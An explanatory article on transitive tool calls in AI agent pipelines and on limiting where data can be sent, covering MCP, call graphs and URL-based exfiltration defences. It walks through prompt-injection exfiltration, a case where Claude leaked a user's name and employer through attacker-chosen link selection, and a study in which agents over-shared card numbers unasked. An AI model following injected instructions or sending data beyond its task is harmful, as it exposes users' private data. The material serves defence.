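# Transitive tool calls in AI agent pipelines and how to limit where data can be sent

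## What happens when a tool calls other tools

An AI agent is a language model that an ordinary program, the agent runtime, runs in a loop. The model picks an action, such as a database query or an email, the runtime carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks again. Engineers call these actions tools. A transitive tool call is a further call that a tool, sub-agent or generated program makes while serving the agent's call. For example, a tool that turns text into a PDF may first send the text to a translation company. The operator, the company that set up the agent, may never have heard of the translation company.

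Most of the worry is about data. An operator that gives an agent access to customer records wants to control who receives them. It can do this with a destination constraint, a rule that limits which parties or addresses a call may send data to. Such a rule is easy to write for calls the agent makes itself, but hard for those one or two calls further on, because the operator's software often has no record of them.

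Agents commonly reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting them to tool servers. *Ads for Agents* (2026), a survey of advertising in tool results, probed MCP servers across the internet on November 12, 2026 and counted 98,542 remote servers with at least one tool, offering about 1.18 million tools in total. That figure excludes any other services those tools rely on.

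### The agent loop

A hypothetical company runs a customer-support agent with four tools. The tool read_account fetches a customer record from the company's database, web_search searches the web, send_email sends email, and make_report, which another firm hosts, turns text into a formatted document. An employee types, "Summarise account 4417 and email the summary to its manager."

The runtime sends the model this message and a list of the tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The model replies with a structured request to call read_account with the argument 4417. The tool has not run yet. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The runtime reads the request, queries the database, adds the record to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back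 to the model. The model may then request another tool, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting one.

An operator can step in between a model's request for a tool call and its execution. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that developers who use the company's agent toolkit can attach hooks, which are functions that intercept, change or block a call before it runs. A hook receives only the call as the model wrote it, with a tool name and some arguments. The model has little more information, since it receives the tool's schema and later the result, but never the code behind the tool.

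Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, where a single request from the operator's application can set off several searches before any response comes back. The application usually learns what ran only afterward, when it is too late to block it. If the model itself runs on its developer's servers, the account record goes there too, because every turn of the loop sends the conversation again.

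### What an MCP client and server each receive

The read_account tool could be a function inside the runtime. The make_report tool belongs to someone else, so the company would probably use MCP for it. In MCP, the application that contains the agent is called the host. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates a separate client for each server, and each client exchanges messages only with that server.

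Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes a short exchange. The client asks for a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input schema, with a few optional fields. After the model chooses a tool, the client sends its name and arguments, and the server returns a result. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed sessions from the standard, so each request is now self-contained and includes the protocol version and the client's name and capabilities.

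The document service therefore gets the text of the summary and the name of the calling application. It does not get the employee's request or the rest of the conversation, and it cannot see the company's other servers. The Model Context Protocol project made this separation a design principle. It protects the operator, but it also means the host cannot see inside the document service.

A conscientious vendor might mention its translation provider in the tool's description, but the standard has no dedicated place for this information. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project lists four yes-or-no hints that a server can attach to a tool. One of them, openWorldHint, covers contact with outside systems. It defaults to yes and cannot name the outside party. Clients must also treat every hint as untrusted unless they already trust the server. Yet *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world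 MCP Servers* (2026) points out that models choose tools solely from the descriptions that servers supply.

Ordinary software already has problems because the host and the server don't know what the other does. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) describes a database server in MCP's official registry with a tool that deletes a whole database. The tool asks the user to confirm through the host, but if the host does not support such questions, the tool deletes the database without asking. Four agent products, Cline, LibreChat, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Semantic Kernel, by default neither relay these questions nor ask the user themselves before an MCP call. With these defaults, the tool deletes the database without anyone's approval, and the server cannot tell whether the host asked.

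### Transitive calls and composition

One call can lead to another in three ways, and a defence that works for one may do nothing for the others.

The tool's own code may call another service. When the support agent calls make_report, the document service sends the text to a translation provider and uses a separate company to host images, as its programmers decided long before the agent made its call. In MCP, a common form of this arrangement is the proxy server, which connects its clients to a third party's service under one identity. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* notes that this identity can be fixed, the same whichever client started the request. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) finds that the systems behind MCP servers generally work the same way, authorising requests by the server's identity without any information about the agent or its purpose.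 So the translation provider receives a request from the document service, with no information about the support agent.

A tool can have legitimate reasons to send data to another service. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), which tests a protective layer for MCP tools, includes a workflow in which one call sends an invoice to a text-recognition host and returns a payslip only to the agent. The two recipients are entitled to different data, and the protective layer let the call run normally.

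A sub-agent, or a program that the model writes, may also make the further calls. In Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, the model writes Python code that runs in an isolated container. Whenever the code calls one of the developer's tools, it pauses while the developer's application carries out the call. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives an example in which a single script looks up the expenses of twenty employees and returns only the names of those over budget to the model. The runtime still handles each lookup, but the model never receives the intermediate results, so it cannot detect anything odd in them.

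Developers can control which tools such code may use through the allowed_callers field in each tool definition. The value "direct" reserves a tool for calls that the model makes itself. Each call also includes a caller field that identifies its origin, so the application can check where it came from. This check is useful because Anthropic says the setting means the model is "guided to" call the tool directly, which is weaker than a guarantee. For its web fetch tool, however, Anthropic describes the same setting as restricting the tool to direct calls.

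OpenAI has built nearly the same control. Its *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends direct calls for actions that write data or need approval, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary", and tells developers to check arguments and permissions on every call, including those from generated programs. The generated programs run without direct network access, so they can reach external systems only through tools the developer has enabled.

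The support company would benefit from making send_email direct-only, because each email would then be a separate request from the model, visible in the conversation, instead of one line in a loop. But the setting only controls who may call the tool. It doesn't limit who can receive the email or affect what make_report does on another firm's servers.

A sub-agent is another model with its own loop, which the main agent starts and gives a task. How much the company can see of a sub-agent's work depends on who runs it. If the company's runtime runs it, the runtime also carries out its tool calls. If an outside firm runs it, the company knows as little about the sub-agent as about make_report. The depth of these calls has no natural limit. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, notes that calls "may nest or cascade to downstream tools/agents."

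People easily confuse transitive calls with composition, in which the agent itself calls each tool and passes data between them. For example, the agent calls read_account, reads the record, and puts part of it into the arguments of send_email. Composition can leak data just as badly as a transitive call, but both calls go through the runtime, so the runtime can in principle enforce a rule that connects them, for instance with labels that travel with the data.

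### One request, six calls

Suppose the customer on account 4417 has complained about an error code, and the account's manager works in Munich. The agent reads the record, looks up the code on the web, writes a summary, calls make_report to produce it in German with a usage chart, and emails the file.

| Call | Who makes it | Who receives data | What the runtime has on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_account | The agent | The company's own database | Account number and full result |
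| web_search | The agent | A search provider | Query and results, though only afterwards if the model's developer runs the search |
| make_report | The agent | The document service | Summary text and finished file |
| Translation | The document service | The translation provider | Nothing |
| Image hosting | The document service | The image host | Nothing |
| send_email | The agent | The mail provider and the manager | Recipient and content |

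The company's log correctly shows four calls, but it omits two of the firms that now hold data from account 4417. An administrator who approved every line of the log would have unknowingly approved those two firms.

At the email step, the runtime does have the information it needs to check where data is going. *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a benchmark for agent privacy, uses an email tool that takes the recipient and the message body as separate arguments, so a checking program can compare them without extracting an address from running text. The benchmark sorts its tools into those that find records, those that read them and those that transmit data, and it checks only the ones that transmit. This works for the services it covers but would fail for web_search, which looks like a reading tool but sends its query to an outside company. If the agent puts the customer's name in the query, the search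 provider receives it.

### Prompt injection and exfiltration

Suppose a web page about the error code also contains a sentence, written by a stranger, that tells any AI reading it to send customer records to another address. Instructions like this, placed in material the agent reads, are called prompt injection. If the agent complies, it sends private data to someone with no right to it, which is called exfiltration. The stranger needs no password or access to the company's systems, because the agent reads the page and sends the data itself.

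*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it, and the model may follow the line as if the recruiter had written it. This can happen because a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no built-in division between instructions and data. Databases have such a division, so SQL injection, an older attack that slips commands into a database query, can be reliably prevented. Programmers can send the query and the data separately, and the database engine will never run the data as a command.

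David C thinks prompt injection may never get such a cure. This is an expert's judgement, not a proof, and developers do train models to prioritise genuine instructions. But even for someone more hopeful about that training, it makes sense to assume an attacker can use any tool the agent has, and to put limits, such as destination constraints, in ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. Anthropic takes a similar approach with web fetch. It warns of exfiltration when a model handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data, and it restricts which web addresses the model may open based on where those addresses came from.

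### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

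Users could also ask the compiler to write debugging output to a file of their choice. One user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

No single component had misbehaved. Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. The engineers tried a "switch hats" command that let the compiler choose between the two, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have had no such reference to give the compiler.

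An agent is a confused deputy on a larger scale. It holds the company's credentials, acts for an employee and reads text from strangers, all in one conversation. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes the result: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The recipient field of send_email plays the same role as the compiler's file name, because the agent can enter any address and the credential works for all of them. In the benchmark's email tool, the server sets the sender and the agent can't change it, but the agent still chooses the recipient.

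*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains why the problem is worse for agents than for Hardy's compiler. A compiler follows fixed rules, while a model's decisions are probabilistic and shift with the wording of its input. An agent's authority also passes through a chain of people, runtimes, sub-agents and services, and the attacker's request looks like ordinary content, such as a line in an email. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the restriction that the task was read-only. The sub-agent's tool has a valid credential and carries out the request. The last service in the chain can verify who called it but cannot tell that the call originated in a stranger's email.

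Sub-agents make this easier because they tend to take instructions at face value. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this to training, because developers generally don't teach models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. An agent without permission for an action can therefore ask another agent that has it. *Delegation Without Trust* proposes that every hop carry cryptographic proof that traces back to a person's grant of authority. Forwarding the original caller's credential down the chain is not a substitute. The Model Context Protocol project forbids servers from doing this, partly because the final service's logs may then show the wrong source for a request.

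If such proof existed for every call in the Munich request, it would show that an employee asked for the summary, that the agent called make_report to produce it, and that the document service called the translation provider to finish the job. Nobody was confused, yet a company that the operator never chose still has the customer's complaint. Who caused a call and who will receive the data are therefore separate questions, and both need answers for every call in a pipeline. The reverse of the Munich case is also possible, because an attacker's text can cause an email that goes to the right manager.

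## Finding every place a tool call can reach

A company that wants to limit where its data goes first needs to know where it could go. The log of the Munich request left out the translation provider and the image host, so the company can use a call graph instead. In programming, a call graph is a diagram of which parts of a program call which others. Here, each node is a tool or a service, and an arrow, or edge, runs from each node to every service it can call.

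### Building the graph

The support company can build its graph in four steps.

1. List every tool the agent can call, including any that only a sub-agent or a generated program uses.
2. Draw an edge from each tool to each service it can call, then do the same for those services until no new ones appear.
3. Write down who operates each node.
4. Work out each tool's reachable set, meaning every destination that a call to the tool can lead to.

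The last step is a short calculation. For a tool t, let D(t) be its own destinations: the firm that runs it, plus any address it sends data to at the caller's request. If t calls the services u₁, u₂ and so on, its reachable set is

R(t) = D(t) ∪ R(u₁) ∪ R(u₂) ∪ …

where ∪ merges sets and drops duplicates. Sometimes two services call each other, so each set depends on the other. The company then starts with every node's own destinations, adds the sets of the services that node calls, and repeats until no set grows.

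| Tool | Own destinations | Services it calls | Reachable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_account | The company | None | The company |
| web_search | The search provider | None known | The search provider |
| make_report | The document service | Translation, image hosting | The document service, the translation provider and the image host |
| send_email | The mail provider and any address the agent enters | None known | The mail provider and any address |

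So make_report reaches three operators, though the agent deals with only one. send_email can reach anyone with an email address, because the model fills in the recipient. Each tool should have its own set of destinations, because a single set for the whole agent would be "any address", which wouldn't show the company where make_report can send data.

Marking each service's operator matters because one firm can run two services. If the document service ran translation software on its own machines, the graph would still have that edge, but one fewer firm would hold the customer's complaint.

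These sets describe what tools do when they work as built. A compromised tool can send data wherever its network connection allows, which is often anywhere. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, cites an analysis by the software company Docker in which 33% of tools had unrestricted network access.

### Evidence for an edge

The calculation is easy once the edges are known, but finding them is hard. The company can look for them in the server's declarations, its source code, and the traffic it sends.

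Declarations are the easiest to collect, but MCP has no dedicated field for the other services a tool calls, and tool descriptions are often wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* compared descriptions with code for 17,030 Python tools and found 1,907 mismatches across 35% of the servers. A further 2,170 tools had no description. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects, such as sending data elsewhere. One tool was described as converting a "local PDF file" to text, but its code uploaded the file to an outside service. A language model made these comparisons, and human reviewers overturned only 13 of the 400 verdicts they checked.

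Even collecting the declarations can be difficult. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to contact all 29 remote MCP endpoints in the official registry and 150 from Smithery, a commercial marketplace, drawn from its most popular, middling and obscure listings. Only 76 of the 179 accepted a connection within five seconds. Of those, 63 refused to list their tools without credentials, seven listed them openly and six failed in other ways. A paying customer with credentials could see more tool lists, but these don't show the services behind each tool.

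Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, but that may be too early. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found no version record in the official registry from before September 2025. Either way, the measurements cover a much smaller ecosystem than today's.

Source code is better evidence when the company can get it. In *From REST to MCP*, Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2026) read the code of 116 official MCP servers. Each server had at least ten stars on GitHub and came from a vendor that also publishes a REST API, an ordinary web interface for other programs. For each tool, they started at the handler, the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, and followed the code until it first contacted an outside service.

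They had to leave out two servers because these generate their tools from each user's settings and have no fixed list to trace. Of the remaining 114 servers, 87 called the vendor's REST API from every tool, 14 called it from only some tools, and 13 used other means, such as a direct database connection. The share of servers that use a REST API is probably lower among MCP servers in general, since the researchers only considered vendors that had one.

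Of the 87, 80 did little more than pass the request to the vendor and return the answer. The other seven had more complicated tools, some of which combined several outside calls or invoked a language model.

This kind of tracing reliably finds the first edge but goes no further. For make_report, it would find the document service's API but miss the translation provider one step beyond it. Most of these servers are thin wrappers, so most of the data handling happens behind the vendor's API, in code that customers usually can't read.

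Automated code analysis can miss even the first edge. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, in which a code scanner flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) offers a general explanation. MCP servers register their tools in many styles, so standard analysers don't recognise the tools as points where outside input enters. A tool's arguments may also pass through several helper functions before they reach a network call.

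The third option is to run the server and watch what it does. In the same test, this flagged all nine servers, whatever their language. The sandbox in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) intercepts and logs each web request that an MCP server makes to an outside service. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) plants marked test data before recording outgoing traffic, and falls back on declared metadata when it can't fully run a server.

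Traffic is the most direct evidence that an edge exists, but the absence of traffic is weak evidence that there is no edge. If the company tests make_report only with English reports, the tool may never contact the translation provider. The company also can't run a server that exists only on another firm's machines, so for make_report it would observe only its own request to the document service.

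Network addresses can also be misleading. Of the 76 servers that Sohail reached, 65 were on the network of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many other companies. A log of only addresses would show Cloudflare for most of the servers, not the firms that run them.

### Recording an edge that nobody can see

For make_report, all three kinds of evidence could fail to reveal the translation provider. The company should still put something in the graph where the provider would go. Otherwise, the reachable set of make_report would contain only the document service, repeating the mistake in the log.

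A better entry is a node marked "unknown", attached to the last service the company can see. The entry should include who operates that service, what data the company sends it, what evidence the company looked for, and the date. The set of destinations is then the document service plus "unknown". When the company checks whether every destination in a set is acceptable, it should treat "unknown" like "any address", because it can't rule out any recipient.

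The company can narrow the "any address" entry itself, because its runtime can check each email's recipient before sending it. The runtime has no access to the document service's choice of translator, so to replace the "unknown" entry with names, the company has to ask the vendor or change vendors.

Asking the document service which subcontractors it uses may work better than expected. Under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a firm that processes personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation to bring in subcontractors. If that authorisation is general, the firm must tell the customer about changes in advance. The document service may therefore already have a list that includes the translation provider and image host. The company can add both to its graph as "declared by vendor", with the date. This is weaker evidence than observed traffic, but much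 better than having no entry for them.

### Paths that run through the agent

A reachable set covers only the calls that tools make. It leaves out composition, where the agent itself carries data between tools, such as the customer's record from read_account to make_report. To find everywhere the record can go, the company needs to know which tools can pass data to which others, then merge the reachable sets of all the tools on those paths.

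*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such paths. It focuses on over-exposure, where an agent sends a tool more data than the task needs. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment. With no attacker involved, the agent reads the transaction log and sends the credit card number and security code as well.

Their definition can be checked field by field. A field is over-exposed if the first tool returned it and the agent sent it on, but the user didn't ask to send it and the receiving tool didn't strictly need it for the task.

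AgentRaft first builds a graph of the agent's tools, with an edge wherever one tool's output could serve as another's input. To find these edges, it compares data types, then uses a language model to check whether each connection makes sense. Next it lists every path without loops from a tool that reads user data to one that sends data to others. For each path, it generates user requests that should lead the agent along it, along with invented personal and business data. It then runs the agent, marks the fields that the user did not ask to share, and tracks whether they reach the sending tool. Finally, three language models vote on whether the receiving tool needed each field, guided by European, Californian and Chinese privacy law.

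The researchers built four agents of their own for the test, using tools from an MCP marketplace, and ran them on GPT-5.1. They could not test commercial agents, whose internal records are closed to outsiders. The results were poor for privacy:

- Of 608 paths, 347 (57%) exposed data beyond what the task needed in at least one of five attempts.
- Of 3,035 requests, 1,158 (38%) led to over-exposure.
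- Within those 1,158 requests, 1,803 of the 2,756 fields sent (65%) were unnecessary.

The last figure excludes requests that went well, so the share across all requests would be lower. In the path figure, a path counts as exposed after one bad run in five.

The detection method was accurate when checked manually. The graph contained about 94% of the true edges, and about 96% of its edges were real. On a sample of requests with over-exposure, the three-model vote found 98% of the unnecessary fields, and 97% of the fields it flagged were unnecessary. Single models did noticeably worse.

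The graph also reduced the number of requests needed. For the office agent, AgentRaft found 99% of the 94 known leaky paths with 150 requests, while requests written without the graph found only about a fifth after 300. But AgentRaft had also flagged 94 paths in its own full run on that agent, so the 99% measures how quickly the method finds the leaks it can detect. It doesn't show how many leaks the method misses.

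The edges in AgentRaft's graph are the hand-offs between tools that the agent itself makes. For the support agent, AgentRaft could find that account data flows from read_account through make_report to send_email, and that the agent includes the customer's phone number when the manager only needed a summary. It could not find the translation provider, because that call happens inside make_report. The company therefore needs both graphs.

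### How the graph goes stale

The simplest way for a graph to become outdated is for the company to add a tool. Suppose the support agent gets create_ticket, which files a ticket with an outside firm that then emails everyone following the case. The new tool's reachable set includes the ticketing firm and the followers, and read_account, web_search and make_report can now send their output to create_ticket. The number of paths grows faster than the number of tools. Lin and colleagues' office agent had 23 tools and 154 paths from a data source to an outside recipient.

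Tools also change after the company has approved them. Kraishan took a snapshot of the 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had published more than one. In about 41% of those, the description or destination had changed at least once while every identifier stayed the same. In 370 cases, the server's remote address moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The registry also stores no tool definitions, so it doesn't record changes to what a tool does.

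Many other entries stay the same for months. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days, from April to July 2026, and found that about 12% of entries changed within 30 days. Three-quarters of the servers with a long enough record never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes. However, re-checking that top 5% caught only about 27% of the servers that changed next, even with new servers excluded because they have no history to rank.

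*Exposed by Design* (2026), a security scan of MCP servers on the open internet, confirmed 464 servers in one run, but 193 of them were unreachable about three days later.

One defence is to store a hash of each tool's definition, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, and check that it still matches on each connection. This catches a rewritten description or a new argument, but not a change in the code behind an unchanged definition. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same test inputs to 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven began to answer differently, although the researchers had fixed the version numbers.

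Comparing answers, as their method does, catches some of what a hash misses, but it fails when a tool sends data somewhere new and returns the same answer as before. This happened in 2025, when an update to an unofficial server for the Postmark email service began copying users' emails to an outsider. Similarly, if the document service switched to another translation provider, the definition of make_report would stay the same and the German text might hardly change.

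The rule for recomputing therefore needs both triggers and a calendar. The company should recompute when:

- it adds or removes a tool, or changes what a tool may do;
- a tool's definition, package version or host address differs from the stored copy;
- a vendor announces a new subcontractor, or traffic goes to a destination outside the tool's reachable set;
- a fixed period has passed, even if nothing seems to have changed.

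The first three triggers need only a partial update. A change at one node affects only the reachable sets of that node and the nodes that can reach it, so a new translation provider changes the set for make_report but not the one for send_email. The company should also redraw the agent's hand-offs if a tool's inputs or outputs have changed. Kraishan recommends requiring fresh consent for a new host address. The company could do the same for any new destination and hold the tool until someone approves it.

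The full check at fixed intervals is meant to find changes that give no signal, and it should include asking vendors again about their subcontractors. Bharti also recommends combining a regular full check with a check whenever a hash changes. No study cited here establishes the best interval, but a month is a reasonable start. At Bharti's rate, a company that uses ten outside servers would find about one changed registry entry in each monthly check.

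## Why checking the origin of a tool or address is not enough

Many companies decide whether to trust a tool or a piece of data by checking where it came from, called its provenance. In an agent pipeline, this check can cover the identity of a tool or the origin of an instruction, argument, or web address. For the support agent, passing this check would establish the following.

| Check | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
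|---|---|---|
| Identity of a tool | make_report belongs to the document service that the company chose | What the service's code does today, and which other firms it calls |
| Origin of an instruction or argument | The recipient's address came from the account record | Whether the record is right, and whether that person should get this data |
| Origin of a web address | The model did not build the address out of private data | Why the model picked this address over others, and who learns of the choice |

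All three checks can pass while the customer's complaint goes to a firm that nobody at the support company has heard of.

### The identity of a tool

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key released a file. A registry entry connects a tool's name to the account that published it, and a login or web certificate shows who is at the other end of a connection. But a familiar identity reveals little about what a tool will do next, as the malicious Postmark server of September 2025 showed.

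Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software, had published an official MCP server on GitHub, but not on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. An independent developer put a copy on npm under the name postmark-mcp. According to Koi, the security company that disclosed the incident, the first fifteen versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to September 17, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to September 25, so the copying had gone on for about eight days by then.

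Users had ordinary reasons to trust the package. The developer used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects, and other developers recommended the tool to their teams. Version 1.0.16 would have passed a check that it came from the same account as version 1.0.15. It would also have passed a check of the tool's definition, because by Koi's account the extra line was the only change.

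Koi estimated that the package copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that about 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that these represented 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi admits this is a guess, and one download need not mean one organisation. After Koi contacted the developer, the package disappeared from npm, but it stayed on machines that already had it. Koi and Postmark told users to uninstall it, search their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

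If the support company had built send_email on this package, the runtime's log would show one email to the account's manager, and the tool would report success. A log of network connections wouldn't reveal the hidden copy either, because it was sent by adding another recipient to the same email. The company's machine could contact the same mail provider as before, and the provider would deliver both copies.

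The victims had approved this tool, but Postmark stated that it had no involvement with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident. A stricter identity check would have blocked it. Some packages carry a signed record of the source code and build system that produced them. The developer could not have produced such a record for Postmark's own GitHub project, so a company that required one from that project would have rejected postmark-mcp from the first version.

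Stricter checks fail when an attacker compromises the real publisher. In November 2025, a worm that spread through npm infected the MCP server package of Postman, an unrelated company that makes tools for testing APIs. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that the package contained malicious code that steals access tokens. The package was in npm's @postman namespace, so checking its name and publisher would not have revealed the attack.

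A larger attack in May 2026 also got past checks of signed build records. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, describes how attackers compromised 84 package files across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The attackers ran their own code inside TanStack's genuine build process and used its genuine credentials, so the resulting records had valid signatures and accurately named the repository, the workflow and the builder. A customer who checked all three would have accepted the packages.

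SLSA argues that its Level 3 would have prevented this attack because it requires a build platform to isolate builds from one another and keep signing credentials out of their reach. npm's built-in records reach only Level 2. The argument is convincing for this attack, since the attackers relied on the lack of these protections, but SLSA acknowledges that no build record can show whether the code that ran was the code its producer intended. TanStack has since removed the risky workflow setting, pinned its build components to exact versions and required stronger logins.

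Both build runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, an anomaly that was visible from outside. SLSA estimates that an alert for this could have cut the exposure by hours. The build's behaviour would have triggered such an alert regardless of who published the packages.

Companies that install packages on their own machines can also protect themselves by staying on a version they have reviewed. Anyone who had fixed postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would have kept a working tool that didn't secretly copy their emails. The support company can't do this with make_report, because the document service can change its software at any time. A web certificate confirms that the company is connected to the document service, but it doesn't show when the service switches to another translation provider.

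### Addresses that are already in the conversation

Even opening a web page can send data out, because the site's owner receives the full address and most sites log it. If a stranger's text persuades an agent to add a customer's phone number to the end of an address on the stranger's site and open it, the number ends up in the stranger's log.

Anthropic's web fetch tool, which lets the company's model Claude open web pages, blocks this simple leak by opening only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. According to the June 2026 version of *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers, these can come from the user's messages, the results of tools that the developer runs, or earlier searches and fetches. Claude therefore cannot open an address that it has put together itself. Ordinary software enforces the rule, so it holds even when the stranger's text has fooled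 the model.

The strength of this rule depends on who can put addresses into the conversation. When the tool came out in September 2025, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, hoped it would accept addresses only from the user's messages, but he concluded that it also accepted them from tool results. Anyone whose page the agent reads could therefore add permitted addresses.

*The Memory Heist* (Paul, July 2026) describes a test in which Claude's consumer chat app leaked personal data. The app keeps a summary of each user's past conversations and can search them. It could open an address if it appeared in the user's message or in search results, or if a page that the tool had already fetched linked to it. The last condition allowed the leak, because a site's owner decides which links its pages contain. The owner could offer Claude a set of links and learn something about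 the user from which one it opened. Repeating this over several pages gave Paul's test site the user's name, home town and employer, although Claude never composed an address.

Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Anthropic has since fixed this by stopping its web fetch tool from following links it finds in fetched pages. Paul received no bounty, because Anthropic said its own staff had already identified the problem. The fix also blocks some legitimate uses. An agent that opens the index of a manual, for example, can no longer follow a link to the right chapter unless a search also returns that chapter.

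Paul tested the chat app, so developers who build on the web fetch tool should confirm that their version has the same fix. Anthropic also offers developers a setting, url_sources, that excludes addresses found only in the results of the developer's own tools. If the support agent could fetch pages, this setting would be worth turning on, because the account record includes complaints in which customers can put links.

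### How much a choice of links can carry

The leak that Paul found has a size, which information theory supplies. A choice among n options carries at most log₂(n) bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If an agent can choose among 32 permitted links, each fetch carries up to log₂(32) = 5 bits. If it makes k fetches with n links available each time, the total is at most

k × log₂(n) bits.

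A four-digit account number such as 4417 is one of 10,000 possibilities, or about 13.3 bits, so three fetches, each choosing among 32 links, are enough to reveal it (15 bits in total). A ten-digit phone number is about 33.2 bits and takes seven fetches. These figures are the best case for the site's owner. They assume that the owner sees every request and has decided in advance what each link stands for, and that the model always picks the intended link.

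Under this formula, cutting the number of links from 1,024 to 32 removes 97% of them but only halves the leak, from 10 bits per fetch to 5. Halving the number of fetches also halves the total leak and is much easier. Anthropic's max_uses setting caps the number of fetches, and a cap of three would have protected the phone number in this example, though not the account number. The June 2026 documentation lists no default cap, so a developer has to set one. The cap applies to each request separately, so a long conversation can leak more than a short one.

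Checking origins cannot prevent all leaks while the agent can still make requests that an attacker can observe. Even a single permitted link can leak one bit, because the agent can either open it or not. One bit is enough to reveal some sensitive facts, such as whether a named customer has an overdue bill.

### Addresses that are already public

OpenAI's crawler builds an index of public web pages without access to any user's conversations or account. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, a program checks whether that exact address is already in the index. If it is, the page loads. Otherwise, the agent has to try another website, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation.

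OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an address that was already public, independently of any user's conversation, is much less likely to contain that user's private data. An address that ends in a customer's phone number would normally fail a test of whether it was already public, because no crawler would have found it.

OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted websites. First, many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link that starts on a trusted site can end somewhere else. Any list of allowed destinations has this problem. Second, people visit far more sites than any list contains, so a strict list would produce frequent warnings, and people who see many warnings learn to click through them.

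The argument about warnings is strong for a consumer assistant that browses the whole web, but much weaker for the support company, whose agent needs only a few outside services. The company's list would be short, and warnings would be rare enough to deserve attention. The company could also use both tests, since a public address can still belong to a firm that should not receive customer data.

OpenAI says the check guarantees only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. OpenAI does not promise that a page is truthful or free of harmful instructions, and it treats the check as one of several layers of defence.

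Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he calls the check a significant improvement but names remaining risks. The main one, as in Paul's finding, is that an attacker can publish ordinary pages, wait for the crawler to index them and then learn something from which ones the agent opens. OpenAI's paper acknowledges this risk. With 36 indexed pages, each fetch can carry about 5.2 bits. Rehberger notes that an attacker could use thousands of pages, and at 4,096 pages each fetch would carry 12 bits.

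Rehberger suggests that OpenAI stop the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, or keep a temporary copy of each page so that a repeat visit never reaches the site. With 36 pages and ten fetches, a ban on repeats lowers the maximum an attacker could extract only from about 52 bits to 50, so it would hardly protect a phone number. But because each page would work only once, the whole session could leak at most about 140 bits, however long it lasts. That would stop an attacker from extracting a long document through a small set of pages, though not through thousands.

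The other risk is that some programs don't use the check. An earlier version of OpenAI's protection was missing from its macOS and iOS apps, and Rehberger points out that developers inside a large company may not know a safeguard exists.

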